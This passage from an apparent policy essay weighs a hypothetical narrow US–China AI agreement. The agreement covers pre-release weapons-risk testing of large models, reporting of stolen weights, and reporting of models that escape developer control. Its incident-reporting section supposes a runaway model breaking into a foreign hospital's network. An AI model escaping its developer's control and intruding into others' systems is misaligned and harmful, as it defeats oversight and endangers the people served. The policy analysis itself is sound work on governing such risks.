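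Treaty advocates reply that somebody has to prepare drafts and methods of checking compliance before an opening comes. Leicht largely agrees about drafts, as do Wilkinson and colleagues. For example, American officials had a full draft of an amendment on HFCs years before governments were ready to adopt one in Kigali. The two sides disagree about whether to prepare a complete treaty or separate parts. Separate parts look more useful because nobody knows which crisis they will have to fit.

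Advocates of preparing before a crisis have a stronger case for equipment than for text. Lawyers could write a short agreement in a week, but equipment such as protected counters inside chips would take years to develop and deploy. If governments wait for a crisis before starting, they will have to rely on visits, interviews and switching chips off.

### A narrow agreement, worked through

Suppose American and Chinese negotiators wanted something stronger than the September channel but much weaker than the MIRI draft. They might agree on the following terms:

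1. Each government tells the other within 72 hours of learning that a developer has lost control of a model that then entered computers in the other country, or that someone has stolen the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations.
2. Each government makes its developers test new models above that size, before release, for their ability to help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or attacks on vital networks. Developers must reduce any serious risk before releasing the model. Each government certifies that the tests took place but keeps the results.
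3. Experts from both countries meet twice a year to compare their tests on a model that anyone can download.
4. The agreement leaves out armed forces, intelligence agencies and chip exports.
5. It takes effect when both countries ratify it, lasts five years and allows withdrawal on four months' notice.

The agreement avoids several of the usual causes of failure. Only two states draft it, so states with nothing to lose can't outvote the ones it would burden. It delays some products but doesn't ban any future level of capability. It binds both main rivals on the same terms and doesn't require them to disclose weights, code or training data. Because it excludes the armed forces, it should also fall outside the American law on armaments.

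American companies could probably accept the agreement's testing duty, since the largest already test their models for such dangers. The campaign fund that wants light national rules in place of state laws might support the agreement if Congress put the testing duty in a law that replaced the states' versions. That would lose the support of some safety campaigners, who regard the state laws as stronger. A congressional–executive agreement would be the natural form, and a president would need about 60 senators to vote for a deal with China.

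China might object to the testing rule. If an American company finds its model is dangerous, it can still sell access to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A Chinese company that publishes its model's weights doesn't have that option, because it can't control who downloads them. The same rule would restrict China's developers more. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would treat pressure on its open models as an attempt to hold back its industry. The negotiators could exempt published models, but anyone can use those, including the criminals and terrorists whom Bessent wanted to stop.

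The duty to report stolen weights would often require American officials to tell China, their main suspect, what they had discovered. They would probably find a reason to delay. Limiting the duty to thefts by criminals wouldn't help much, since investigators rarely know who the thief is within 72 hours.

Reporting a runaway model is more promising, but only for some incidents. Suppose that admitting an accident would do a government 10 units of harm, and that it would suffer 100 if the other side mistook the accident for an attack. Reporting is worthwhile if the chance of that mistake is above 10 percent. If the model broke into a foreign hospital's network, the chance might easily be that high, because the hospital would notice and look for a culprit. If nobody in the other country was likely to notice, the government would do better to stay silent, and no inspector could prove that it had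 known.

A channel also works only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. Officials in either country might do the same after an AI accident, especially if their public was already calling it an attack. The agreement could require each side to keep technical staff on duty who could receive a report without a minister's permission. But the agreement could not make ministers believe the report, and it would not cover accidents involving military systems, which might be the most dangerous.
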